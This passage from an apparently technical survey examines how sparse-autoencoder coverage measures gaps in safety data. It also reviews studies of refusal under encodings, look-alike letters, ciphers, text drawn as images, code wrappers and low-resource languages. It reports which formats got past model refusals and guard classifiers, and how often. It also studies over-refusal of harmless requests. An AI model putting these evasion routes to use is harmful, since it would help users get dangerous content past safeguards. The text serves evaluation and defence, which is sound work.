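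A group that fails the tests on new data or matched wording probably reflects how the prompts were assembled. A group that passes every test except the one for an effect on refusal should stay on the list at a lower priority, because a steering experiment can miss an effect by using the wrong layer or strength. Testing the model's answers to prompts in the group is a more reliable way to check whether refusal works there.

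## Measuring which domains the safety data reach

Once developers have a list of domains, they can count how many contain safety examples. If the domains are clusters, developers run each safety example through the model and assign its activation to the nearest cluster. *Qwen-Scope* uses sparse autoencoder features instead of clusters and produces a single percentage. The meaning of that percentage depends on how developers decide which features matter and when an example reaches one.

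### Counting the features that safety examples activate

As in its toxicity test, the *Qwen-Scope* team counts a feature as firing on an example if it is active at any token, however weakly. If $a_f(x,t)$ is the strength of feature $f$ at token $t$ of example $x$, then

$$h_f(x) = \mathbb{1}\left[\max_t a_f(x,t) > 0\right],$$

which is 1 if the feature fires and 0 if it doesn't.

Most features have nothing to do with safety, so the team next selects targets. A judge model reads a short description of each feature and gives the feature a score $s_f$ from 0 to 1 for how relevant it is to safety training. The targets are the features that score at least some threshold $\tau$:

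$$\mathcal{T} = \{f : s_f \ge \tau\}.$$

The team then runs a sample of existing safety examples, the seed data, through the model. A target that fires on none of them is missing, and the team writes new examples for missing targets first. Targets that fire on only a few seed examples can come next if the budget allows. The coverage of a dataset $D$ is the share of targets that fire on at least one of its examples:

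$$\mathrm{Cov}(D) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{T}|}\sum_{f\in\mathcal{T}} \mathbb{1}\left[h_f(x)=1 \text{ for some } x \in D\right].$$

Suppose there are five targets. Three are English requests about fraud, weapons and harassment, and the other two are fraud requests in Zulu and in Base64. The developer starts with 300 English examples, adds 100 more on the same topics, and then adds one fraud request in Base64.

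| Dataset | Fraud | Weapons | Harassment | Targets reached | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 English examples | 100 | 100 | 100 | 3 of 5 | 60% |
| 100 more English examples | 134 | 133 | 133 | 3 of 5 | 60% |
| One fraud request in Base64 | 135 | 133 | 133 | 4 of 5 | 80% |

Measured by coverage, the dataset is unbalanced from the start, the hundred extra examples improve it only slightly, and the Base64 request improves it a lot. Counting examples by harm category would suggest the opposite on all three points.

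Category counts still have advantages over coverage. They don't require access to the model's activations, they remain comparable when the model changes, and they show how many examples each topic has, whereas coverage shows only whether there is at least one.

### The comparison of three data sources

The team tested its measure on Qwen3-8B, using the features for layer 30. The examples came from WildJailbreak, a training collection that contains harmful and benign prompts, each in both direct and adversarial forms. The team compared three ways of building a safety dataset:

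- *Natural sampling* draws examples from WildJailbreak. Coverage rose only gradually, because the targets that remained were increasingly rare.
- *Random safety-related synthesis* has a language model write new safety examples without aiming at any particular feature. It left a substantial portion of the targets uncovered.
- *Feature-targeted synthesis* gives the language model the description of one target and asks for a matching request, then for adversarial rewrites of it. The team keeps an example only if the target fires on it. With the same budget as random synthesis, this reached 99.74% of the targets.

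Much of the advantage of feature-targeted synthesis comes from how the comparison was set up. The team discarded every example that failed to activate its target feature, then measured how many targets the remaining examples activated. Coverage was bound to approach 100% as long as the language model could produce one successful example per target. The result does show that the model could do this from short descriptions, which is useful and was not guaranteed. To find out whether the examples are broader in any other sense, the team would need a measure that was not used to select them, such as features from a separately trained autoencoder or clusters at another layer.

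It is also unclear which features could become targets. The definition uses only the judge's score, but the team says in describing the experiment that it identified the targets from a sample of WildJailbreak. If a feature had to fire in that sample to qualify, then a domain absent from WildJailbreak could not lower measured coverage. The team calls the measure "intentionally coarse" and warns that it does not guarantee better behavior, so it also tested models after training them on the new examples.

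### Measuring against a reference collection

A long list of targets may include features that rarely fire on realistic requests. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Less is Enough*, therefore compare a dataset with a reference collection, which they call the anchor set. Their measure, feature activation coverage (FAC), is

$$\mathrm{FAC} = \frac{|F_{\text{data}}|}{|F_{\text{anchor}}|},$$

where $F_{\text{data}}$ and $F_{\text{anchor}}$ are the sets of relevant features that fire on at least one example in the dataset and in the anchor set. A feature is missing if it fires in the anchor set but not in the dataset. This ties each gap to text that somebody has written, but a domain that the anchor set lacks can never show up as a gap. With an English anchor set, nobody would notice that the safety data contain no Zulu.

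Li and colleagues ran their toxicity experiment on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using an autoencoder with 65,536 features at layer 16. The anchor set was 8,637 examples from HH-RLHF, a public collection that includes ordinary requests for help and deliberate attempts to provoke harmful answers. They found 214 relevant features in the anchor set that their starting data missed. They generated examples for these features, kept 200, and trained a classifier to label user queries as toxic or safe. They tested it on 2,853 queries from real users, of which 7.33% were toxic.

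The measure of success was the area under the precision-recall curve, which is higher when a classifier ranks the rare toxic queries above the rest. Random guessing would score about 7 out of 100. The baseline classifier scored 38.97, and the one trained with the new examples scored 62.60. A classifier trained with the same number of examples from the best of seven other generation methods scored 58.83, and the gap of 3.77 points was smaller than the standard deviation of either result.

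Coverage correlated strongly with the classifier's score across the datasets compared ($r = 0.95$). Measures of variety in the text predicted the score much less well, and the proportion of distinct words correlated negatively with it (about −0.58). But one of the datasets came from a method designed to maximize coverage, and it may have had other strengths.

Li and colleagues ran a more informative experiment that varied coverage directly. They generated examples for 30%, 60% or all of the missing features and trained only the classifier's final layer. The scores were 45.60, 46.62 and 49.12. When they increased each dataset to 200 examples without targeting more features, the scores rose only slightly, so coverage seems to have helped more than the number of examples did.

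They also tried clustering the model's activations with k-means and generating examples for underrepresented clusters. The classifier trained with these examples scored 45.57, compared with 50.61 for examples aimed at randomly chosen features and 62.60 for examples aimed at relevant features that were missing. In this experiment, individual features were a better guide than clusters to which examples to write. Choosing features that were both relevant and missing added about 12 points over choosing them at random, but the comparison does not separate the effect of relevance from that of being missing.

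These results may not apply to safety training, because the classifier only labels text as toxic, which is not the same as refusing. The gains also may not have depended on the distinctions a particular model makes. When Li and colleagues trained a classifier based on Qwen2-7B-Instruct, examples written for Llama's missing features improved its score by 1.60 to 5.13 points more than examples written for Qwen's own. The two models may share many features, or Llama's may have led to better examples. Either way, the result gives little support to the idea that the best data come from the trained model's own domains.

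### When one activation counts as reaching a domain

Both measures depend heavily on the threshold for firing, so a coverage figure means little unless the threshold is also given. Li and colleagues reported that their toxicity data had 81.8% coverage when any activity above 0 counted, 45.8% when the threshold was 1, and 40.7% when it was 2. These percentages appear to be shares of the 214 missing features, so the number reached would have fallen from 175 to 98 and then to 87.

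Counting a feature as reached if it fires at any token raises measured coverage further. With 50 or 100 features active at each token, a 200-token prompt produces up to 10,000 or 20,000 activations, many of them repeats. A long role-play prompt about hacking might mention a pharmacy in passing and count as reaching a feature for drugs. *Qwen-Scope* counts only features active at the last token, though it does so to compare benchmarks. That rule is stricter, but it can miss content from earlier in the prompt.

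Counting how often or how strongly each feature fires would address part of the problem. This made little difference in Li and colleagues' toxicity experiment, where the classifier scored 62.60 with the yes-or-no measure, 61.74 when features were weighted by frequency and 63.01 when they were weighted by strength. The weighting may matter more for safety training, since a single refusal in Zulu may have no effect on how the model answers other requests in Zulu.

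Coverage also counts a target as reached whether the example that activates it is harmful or harmless. If a target for fraud activates only on questions about spotting false invoices, it counts as reached even though no example teaches the model to refuse to help with fraud. A developer can correct this by calculating coverage separately for harmful and harmless examples.

Combinations of features are harder to deal with. The model might represent fraud requests in Zulu with two separate features, one for fraud, which fires in many languages, and one for Zulu text. English fraud examples would then activate the fraud feature, and a harmless Zulu recipe would activate the Zulu feature. Measured coverage would be complete even if the data contained no fraud requests in Zulu. The overlap between toxicity features in different languages, described earlier, makes this a realistic concern.

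Counting pairs of features would reveal such a gap, but the number of pairs grows quickly. Ten features for harm and 20 for language or format would give 200 pairs.

### Coverage at two levels

A less demanding way to handle combinations is to measure feature coverage separately within broad groups. *Hierarchical Data Selection via Manifold Coverage and Sparse Feature Coverage* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar method, MASS, which selects a small subset of a large training collection. MASS first compresses a representation of each input to 32 numbers and uses k-means to form 256 groups. It then selects the same proportion of examples from every group, favoring those that activate features not yet well represented in the group's selection.

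For a candidate example $i$, the gain in coverage is approximately

$$\frac{1}{|\Omega_i|}\sum_{j\in\Omega_i}\frac{k_{ij}}{M_j}\cdot\frac{1}{n_j+1},$$

where $\Omega_i$ is the set of features active on the example, $k_{ij}$ is the strength of feature $j$, $M_j$ is the greatest strength observed for that feature, and $n_j$ is the number of examples already selected from the group that activate it. At full strength, a feature contributes 1 the first time, 1/2 the second time and 1/3 the third. MASS adds a quality score from another model and picks the candidate with the highest total.

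This avoids two weaknesses of a yes-or-no count, because repeated examples still get some credit and faint activations get little. If Zulu requests formed their own group, an English fraud example would not reduce the credit for a fraud example in Zulu. However, MASS selects few examples from small groups because it allocates examples in proportion to group size. A safety developer would probably want a minimum number per group.

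Sun and colleagues tested the method on image-and-text data and did not measure safety. They scored each model relative to one trained on the full collection, which counts as 100. Models trained on 10% of the Vision-Flan collection scored 95.30 with random selection, 97.71 with the broad groups alone, 101.44 with the features alone and 102.12 with the complete method. The groups added only 0.68 points to the features' score. Removing the quality score made a larger difference, lowering the result to 99.96.

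MASS's groups and features also come from a separate model, so they may not match the domains that the model being trained distinguishes. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that MASS can only choose from the examples it receives. If the collection has no fraud requests in Zulu, MASS cannot add them or reveal that they are missing.

### How the judge brings human categories back

Measuring coverage in activations was meant to avoid depending on a human taxonomy, but the judge reintroduces one because it labels features as relevant to safety based on descriptions in words. Li and colleagues used GPT-4o mini as the judge, with rubrics from earlier work. It classified a feature for cheating on school tests as relevant to toxicity and rejected one that fired on the word "According".

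Both decisions seem reasonable, but the same approach could exclude the domains where refusal is most doubtful. A judge would probably reject a feature described as "strings of encoded text" or "words in Zulu" because the description doesn't mention harm. In the invented example, the two targets for Zulu and Base64 might be left off the list, and the original 300 English examples would then score 100%.

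Two human annotators checked a sample of the features that GPT-4o mini had selected for toxicity. They agreed that 84% were relevant and 5% were irrelevant, and the other 11% were unclear or disputed. The annotators saw only features that GPT-4o mini had accepted, so their check doesn't measure how many relevant features it rejected.

Li and colleagues also flipped 20% of the relevance labels. The new list of missing features overlapped with the original by 67% (features on both lists divided by features on either), but the classifier's score fell only from 62.60 to 59.69, so random mistakes did limited damage. A judge that consistently rejects features for languages and formats would instead leave the same gaps every time.

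Developers could rely less on descriptions by choosing targets according to their effect on refusal, as Yeo and colleagues did when they suppressed features and measured the change in compliance. Developers could also add the languages and formats they intend to support, whatever the judge's scores. This would be another list written by people, but it would cover the distinctions that lists of harms usually leave out.

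### Dependence on the autoencoder

Training an autoencoder starts from random numbers, and different starting numbers can produce different features. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compared autoencoders that differed only in their starting numbers. Autoencoders with about 131,000 features, trained on part of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of them. Autoencoders that keep a fixed number of features active, like those in *Qwen-Scope*, depended more on the starting numbers than an older design did. Two developers with the same model and safety data could therefore produce different lists of missing targets.

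The disagreement may be less serious than it seems from the 30% figure. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2 and found that features reappeared about 75% of the time on average. Many recurred in nearly every run, and a smaller group in almost none. The unstable features fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for the stable ones, and more often represented superficial patterns such as word fragments. Removing the unstable features had little effect on how well the autoencoder rebuilt the model's activations.

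Rare features are also the ones most likely to be missing from a safety dataset. Weng, Zheng and colleagues (2025) describe safety as a domain of low-frequency concepts and note that nobody has established which autoencoders represent it in the finest detail. The list of missing targets may therefore contain an unusually high proportion of unstable features, but this is a conjecture because the GPT-2 study did not examine safety features.

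Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable features, taken together, occupy much the same region of the activation space in every run, though each autoencoder divides that region into different features. Developers using two autoencoders could therefore find different features missing from the safety data but the same region poorly covered. Pooling features from several runs and keeping those most likely to reappear produced a more stable dictionary with nearly the same accuracy, so developers could do this before choosing targets.

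A dictionary can reconstruct well and still be unstable. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that autoencoders can perform well with much less data than developers typically use, but that their features become more reproducible as the data increase. An unstable list of features can still lead to useful examples. Li and colleagues' classifier scored between 59.74 and 62.67 with dictionaries of about 16,000 to 131,000 features. The exact coverage percentage is therefore less trustworthy than the practice of writing examples for whatever the data seem to lack.

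### Whether gaps in coverage predict failures

For ordinary abilities, some evidence suggests that features reflect what a dataset tests. *Qwen-Scope* measures how many features pairs of benchmarks share. Of the features active on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, 63% were also active on the harder MATH collection, while only 10% of MATH's features were active on GSM8K. Across 28 pairs of benchmarks, pairs with more overlap tended to have more similar model scores, with a correlation of 0.68, or 0.76 after adjusting for general ability. Safety developers could use the same calculation to see what a new collection adds to their existing data.

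Evidence on finding errors is less encouraging. It comes from tests of neuron coverage, an older measure inspired by software testing. In its simplest form, neuron coverage is the share of a network's neurons that a set of test inputs activates above some threshold. In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) tested several versions on language models. Coverage correctly reflected the variety of the inputs in 26 of 33 configurations and the balance of their categories in 30. But inputs designed to cause errors raised coverage by only 0.32% more than inputs with random noise. Most of the increase apparently came from the inputs being new, regardless of whether the model handled them badly.

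*Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models* (2024) reports a more favorable result, with significant differences in neuron coverage between normal queries and jailbreaks. But Ren and colleagues' comparison with noise suggests that much of such a difference could arise because jailbreaks are unusual text. Neurons are also cruder units than autoencoder features, and neither study measured gaps in safety training data. A feature missing from the safety data is therefore better treated as a reason to test the model's refusals on prompts that activate it than as evidence that those refusals will fail.

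## Testing whether refusal tracks harm in encoded text

Encoded text is useful for testing refusal because capable models can often read it, while safety data probably contain little of it. Developers can also encode any prompt automatically and compare a model's responses to the plain and encoded versions. If the model refuses the plain version but answers the encoded one, its refusal does not extend to that encoding. If it refuses both, the reason is unclear, as it was for GPT-4's and Claude's refusals of Base64 requests in 2023.

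Yuan, Jiao and colleagues (2023) ran CipherChat, an early test of this kind, in *GPT-4 Is Too Smart To Be Safe*. They explained a cipher to GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, showed them a few encoded examples, and then sent encoded requests from 11 categories of harm. In plain text, neither model gave any unsafe answers in the category for crimes. The most effective English cipher writes each letter as its standard computer code. With it, an average of 72.1% of GPT-4's answers and 23.7% of GPT-3.5's were unsafe across the categories. GPT-3.5 often failed to follow the cipher. In a sample of 50 responses from each model, all of GPT-4's made sense, compared with 48% of GPT-3.5's.

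The encoding was only part of the cause, because the examples were also unsafe. When Yuan and colleagues replaced them with harmless ones, the share of GPT-4's answers about crimes that were unsafe fell from 68.3% to 2.0% with computer codes, but only from 55.3% to 39.7% with Morse code. In another condition, they mentioned a cipher but left all the text in ordinary English, and 70.9% of GPT-4's answers were unsafe. The wording around a request can therefore affect refusal as much as the encoding does.

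### The six-cell test

CipherChat looked for unsafe answers, which are informative without a harmless comparison. A refusal is evidence that the model is responding to harm only if it would have answered a harmless request encoded the same way, and researchers have rarely checked this. As an exception, *When "Competency" in Reasoning Opens the Door to Vulnerability* (2024) found that Gemini 1.5 Flash wrongly refused up to 16% of harmless requests in one cipher.

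*Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) makes the comparison systematic. It takes 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set, and 100 harmless requests matched to them by theme. The researchers sent every request in three forms:

| Form | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| Plain | The request alone |
| Template only | The request in ordinary letters, inside a message announcing that it is encoded |
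| Encoded | The same message, with the request actually encoded |

Harmful and harmless requests, each in three forms, make six cells. For each form, the harm gap $\Delta$ is the refusal rate on harmful requests minus the rate on harmless ones. $\Delta$ is 1 if the model refuses every harmful request and no harmless ones.

The plain prompts give a baseline. If a model refuses 90% of harmless encoded requests, the encoding is probably responsible if it refuses 10% of them in plain text, but not if it refuses 85%. The template-only prompts separate two possible causes of a smaller gap:

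$$\Delta_{\text{plain}} - \Delta_{\text{encoded}} = (\Delta_{\text{plain}} - \Delta_{\text{template}}) + (\Delta_{\text{template}} - \Delta_{\text{encoded}}).$$

The first term on the right is the loss from announcing an encoding, and the second is the loss from changing the characters. Researchers who tested only plain and encoded prompts would attribute both losses to the encoding.

The main encoding replaces 21 Latin letters with Cyrillic letters that look almost the same. A person would barely notice the change, but the model receives about four times as many tokens. The table shows refusal rates for four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

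| Model | Plain, harmful | Encoded, harmful | Plain, harmless | Encoded, harmless | Plain gap | Encoded gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.00 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.81 | 0.61 |
| Tülu-3-8B | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.16 | 0.48 | 0.79 | 0.45 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.38 | 0.91 | 0.01 | 0.63 | 0.37 | 0.28 |

With look-alike letters, Llama refused 99 of the 100 harmless requests, and the gap between its refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests fell from 0.82 to 0.00. Qwen refused harmful requests three times as often as harmless ones and kept a gap of 0.61. If the test had used only harmful prompts, Llama would look slightly safer with look-alike letters than without them, and slightly safer than Qwen.

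Without the harmless prompts, Mistral's results would be even more misleading, because the encoding would seem to have made it much safer. It refused 38% of harmful requests in plain text and 91% in look-alike letters, but its refusals of harmless requests rose by more (62 percentage points, against 53 for harmful ones), so most of the change probably had nothing to do with harm. The gap between its two refusal rates fell by 9 points, which could be chance. The gaps in the other three models fell by too much to be chance.

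### The announcement and the characters

The researchers reran all six cells to separate the two causes, so the gaps for plain and encoded text differ slightly from those above.

| Model | Plain gap | Template-only gap | Encoded gap | Loss from template | Loss from characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.83 | 0.16 | −0.01 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.02 | 0.25 |
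| Tülu-3-8B | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.27 | −0.12 | 0.21 |

Llama lost most of its gap from the template alone, with the request still in ordinary letters. It refused 83% of harmless requests when the message around them announced an encoding, compared with 10% when there was no such message. The template hardly affected Qwen, whose loss came from the changed characters. Mistral's template-only figure is the least reliable, because 38% of its responses in that form quoted the request, and the researchers could not tell whether it was answering or just repeating the text.

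The domain where Llama's refusal goes wrong may be messages that mention obfuscation, whatever letters they use. A developer who saw only Llama's results on plain and encoded text might instead label the domain as text in look-alike letters, which would call for different training examples.

### A second encoding

Unicode contains mathematical letters that look like bold type, and three of the four models could read them. Llama and Tülu responded quite differently to these letters than to look-alike letters.

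| Model | Bold, harmful | Bold, harmless | Bold gap | Look-alike gap in the same run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.18 | 0.00 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.86 | 0.09 | 0.77 | 0.59 |
| Tülu-3-8B | 0.44 | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.00 | 1.00 | Not defined | 0.25 |

Llama refused nearly everything in look-alike letters but only 59% of harmful requests in bold ones. The size of the loss therefore depends on both the model and the encoding, and a result for one encoding does not reliably predict the result for another. Mistral refused everything in bold letters because it could not read them, so the researchers did not calculate a gap for it.

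Tülu's harm gaps for the two encodings are similar, but they reflect opposite problems. With look-alike letters, it refused 93% of harmful requests but also 51% of harmless ones, which is over-refusal. With bold letters, it refused 6% of harmless requests but only 44% of harmful ones, so it answered more than half of the harmful requests, as mismatched generalization predicts. Evaluators cannot tell these problems apart from the harm gap alone, so they should also report both refusal rates.

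### What post-training changes

Tülu 3 is useful for another reason. Its developers released a version of the model from each stage of post-training, so researchers can follow the harm gap as training proceeds. These are the results for plain text and look-alike letters:

| | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference training | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, harmful | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
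| Plain, harmless | 0.45 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| Plain gap | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Encoded, harmful | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Encoded, harmless | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.48 |
| Encoded gap | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.46 |

The plain gap rose from 0.55 to 0.80 and the encoded gap from 0.20 to 0.46, both because the model refused fewer harmless requests. Tülu 3's training data include harmless examples chosen to reduce over-refusal, which probably explains the improvement in plain text. Testing only harmful encoded prompts would not have shown the improvement in encoded text, because refusal of those prompts fell from 0.99 to 0.94. That is a difference of five prompts, which could be chance and, if anything, suggests a decline in safety.

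*Refusing Everything Looks Safe* emphasizes that the encoded gap never caught up with the plain gap, since it was 0.35 lower at the start and 0.34 lower at the end. As a proportion of the plain gap, however, the encoded gap rose from about 36% to about 58%, so training did narrow the relative difference. The experiment cannot show whether this improvement spread from plain text, because it compared stages of training rather than training data with and without encoded examples.

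Before they had the plain-text results, the researchers saw refusals of harmless encoded requests fall from stage to stage and concluded that training was undoing the effect of the encoding. They withdrew the claim when they found that refusals of harmless plain-text requests had also fallen.

### Checking the measurements

A model that cannot read an encoding may still refuse everything in it. The researchers therefore asked each model to decode and restate the requests. The models succeeded on 88% to 98% of harmful requests in look-alike letters, but none could read Base64, the main example in Wei and colleagues' study. In two encodings that no model could read, the models refused close to 100% of both harmful and harmless requests, so a test using only harmful requests would have shown almost perfect safety.

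The harm gap could also be misleading if models decoded harmful requests better than harmless ones. The two success rates differed by more than 2 percentage points in only one of 16 combinations of model and encoding. Tülu decoded 88% of harmful requests in look-alike letters and 78% of harmless ones, a difference too small to account for its harm gap.

A more serious problem is that a model sometimes responds to encoded text by repeating it, and the researchers had told the model judging the responses to count these echoes as refusals. When they gave the judge bare encoded text as if it were a response, it recorded a refusal all 1,500 times. They therefore recalculated each gap without the echoes and rejected the result if the gap changed by more than half the width of its confidence interval. The results for look-alike letters passed easily, with a change of only 0.002 for Llama. The results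 for wide versions of ordinary letters failed on three of the four models. For the final version of Tülu 3, removing the echoes reduced the wide-letter gap from 0.42 to 0.16.

This check may favor the paper's conclusion. Across 27 combinations of model and encoding, those with larger harm gaps were more likely to fail the check, so the encodings that passed may make the loss look more typical than it is. The researchers disclose this but keep the check because echoes would otherwise dominate some of the results.

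Even without echoes, this study defines "refusal" broadly enough to include irrelevant answers. Two models from other developers relabeled 200 responses, sampled to include both refusals and answers. Using the same broad definition, they disagreed with the judge in about 4% to 5% of cases in each direction. But by their estimates, 49% to 63% of the responses the judge called refusals were echoes or irrelevant answers. Some of the apparent caution about encoded text may therefore be confusion. No person checked the labels in this experiment.

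A second judge, meant to detect successful jailbreaks, was much worse. It labeled 61% to 70% of responses to harmless plain requests as successful jailbreaks, so the researchers reported only refusal rates.

With 100 prompts in each cell, the study cannot reliably detect differences below about 0.15. Rerunning the test changed the harm gap by 0.01 to 0.06. Llama's loss of 0.82 is far larger than either figure, but its gap of 0.18 with bold letters is close to the 0.15 limit. The researchers also chose their encodings and thresholds using the same 200 prompts, so the test needs to be repeated on new prompts.

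### Recognizing harm or refusing the format

A model could refuse harmful encoded requests because its safety training generalized to encoded text, because it learned to reject unusual text, or because it could not read the request and gave a reply that the judge counted as a refusal. The readability check makes the last explanation unlikely for look-alike letters, and Llama's refusal of harmless requests suggests that it learned to reject unusual text.

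A gap of zero does not prove that Llama treats harmful and harmless requests identically. It refused almost 100% of requests, so it could not have refused the harmful ones much more often. Llama might be closer to answering the harmless requests even though it still refuses them. A graded measure of refusal could detect this, but the study recorded only whether the model refused.

The refusal rates also don't show whether the encoding weakens the model's internal harm signal or only stops refusal from depending on it. The researchers tried to find out by fitting a harmfulness direction on plain prompts and applying it to the encoded ones. It separated harmful from harmless prompts almost perfectly, but they had used the same requests for fitting and testing, so the result could have reflected features of individual requests. When they tested the direction on requests left out of the fitting,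 its AUROC fell to between 0.618 and 0.811, below its performance on plain text. This suggests that the encoding weakened the signal, but with only 100 requests of each kind, the researchers withdrew the original result and left the question open. The answer would affect the remedy, because a weak signal calls for more or better safety data, while an intact one needs to be connected to refusal.

Few people have a good reason to write to a chatbot in look-alike Cyrillic letters, so a developer might reasonably accept refusing all such requests for the sake of safety. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* takes no position on this. The argument is weaker for Base64, which programmers use routinely, and for messages that only mention an encoding.

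Another weakness of blanket refusal is that it stops harmful requests only in formats the model rejects. Llama refused 99% of harmful requests written in look-alike letters but answered about 40% of those written in bold letters. A developer who accepts blanket refusal in one format therefore still has to test other formats, and should not treat the refusals as evidence that the model recognizes harm in that format.

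### Requests drawn as images

Vision-language models, which read images as well as text, can receive a request as a picture of its words. *Blind, Not Weak* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that text-only guard models, which are separate classifiers that screen requests, blocked none of the harmful requests sent this way. When the vision-language model transcribed the images first, the same guards blocked 67% to 90% of the requests.

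Transcription also made the guards block more harmless requests, though the size of the increase varied widely. The table shows the increases in percentage points for Qwen2.5-VL, one of the two vision-language models in the study.

| Guard | Increase for harmful requests | Increase for harmless requests | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard-3 | 70 | 9 | 61 |
| ThinkGuard | 69 | 26 | 43 |
| WildGuard | 84 | 69 | 15 |
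| Qwen3Guard | 80 | 70 | 10 |
| GuardReasoner-VL (already reads images) | 17 | 28 | −11 |

WildGuard had the largest increase on harmful requests, but most of it was matched by an increase on harmless ones. LlamaGuard-3 became much better at telling the two apart. The last column only roughly corresponds to a change in the harm gap, because the harmless requests came from a separate collection designed to sound harmful.

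The guards' results for requests written as code resemble Llama's results for look-alike letters. Zhang and colleagues found that putting harmful requests into a code-completion task reduced blocking from 97.4% to 43.4%, with clear falls for four of the five guards. The fifth, LlamaGuard-3, blocked 94% of harmful requests in both forms, but its blocking of harmless requests rose from 10% to 61% in the code format, so it was partly reacting to the code.

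The study also shows that average success rates across encodings can understate risk, because someone with a harmful request can try several encodings. With the best single guard in place, each of 11 encodings succeeded on only 17% to 20% of harmful requests on average. But different encodings worked on different requests, and at least one succeeded for 66% of requests to one model and 82% to the other.

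### Evidence from frontier models

The six-cell test uses small models, and frontier models can read more encodings. Evaluations of frontier models include encoded requests, but MLCommons (2026), a consortium that develops AI benchmarks, lists encoding among the methods that jailbreak evaluations tend to neglect.

OpenAI (2025) tested its own models and Anthropic's on 60 forbidden questions, each in about 20 variations. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 resisted most of them and failed mainly on Base64-style prompts, a few translations and combinations of attacks. Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 had scattered failures on encoded text. OpenAI's staff read the responses and found many grading errors, often tactful refusals that the automatic grader had marked as compliance. They concluded that these errors caused most of the apparent difference between the two companies' reasoning models.

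In *aiXamine*, Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026) evaluated more than 120 models with 46 tests, one of which sends harmful requests in forms such as Base64 and substitution ciphers. They measured over-refusal separately, using standard sets of unencoded harmless prompts. They found that a model could score 99.3 out of 100 on ordinary safety tests while refusing a third of harmless requests, so a high score on the cipher test could also hide over-refusal.

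In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) built 1,500 jailbreaks from 67 techniques, including text encodings, and used them on requests about weapons and cyberattacks. They called a jailbreak universal if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in one area of risk. They found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Among the 1,000 jailbreaks assembled at random, 63 were universal for Grok 4.5 and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The results do not show how much the encodings contributed. Timm and colleagues tested the models through the companies' own services, which usually include separate filters, so the strong results may be due as much to the filters as to the models' safety training.

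None of these three evaluations sent harmless requests through the same encodings. The results for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are encouraging about misuse, but they do not show whether these models recognize harm in encoded text or refuse the format. Developers already test ordinary requests for both refusal of harmful ones and over-refusal of harmless ones. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 responds safely to nearly all harmful single-turn requests and has one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model. Developers could measure the harm gap for a frontier model with little extra work by sending matched harmful and harmless prompts both encoded and in the template alone.

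## Why refusal weakens in low-resource languages

A developer might accept a model that refuses every request written in look-alike Cyrillic letters, but not one that refuses every request in Swahili, which tens of millions of people speak. In a real language, the model has to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Models often fail at this in low-resource languages, mostly by answering harmful requests they would refuse in English.

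*Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (2023) gave an early demonstration using AdvBench, a public set of harmful instructions. GPT-4 answered fewer than 1% of them in English but nearly half in languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. An attacker who could try each instruction in several low-resource languages succeeded on about 79% of them. In languages with more text online, the success rate stayed below 15%. GPT-4 also failed in harmless ways, for example by naming the language or translating the request instead of answering it.

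More recent results depend heavily on the model. *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter, 2025) tested six models on 200 harmful requests in ten languages, without any jailbreak. The table gives the percentage of unsafe answers in English and the three low-resource languages.

| Model | English | Swahili | Bengali | Telugu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
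| GPT-4o | 4.0 | 5.5 | 8.0 | 4.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 13.5 | 33.0 | 38.0 | 49.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.0 | 45.0 | 54.0 | 50.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 2.0 | 39.5 | 15.5 | 35.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.5 | 17.0 | 44.5 | 47.5 |

The two commercial models, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, both since superseded, refused plain requests at almost the same rate across languages. When Atil and colleagues added a published jailbreak prompt, GPT-4o gave unsafe answers to 15% of requests in English and 82% in Bengali. Claude Sonnet 4 gave no unsafe answers in English but gave them to 47.5% of requests in Swahili. A model that refuses plain requests equally often in two languages may therefore still be easier to jailbreak in one of them.

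Gaps in small open models can be even larger. In *SomaliBench Eval* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B refused all 100 harmful prompts in English but only 7 in Somali. Gemma-2-9B, the best of four models, refused all 100 in English and 60 in Somali. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the average success rate of attacks in low-resource languages ranged from 1% to 37% across seven open models.

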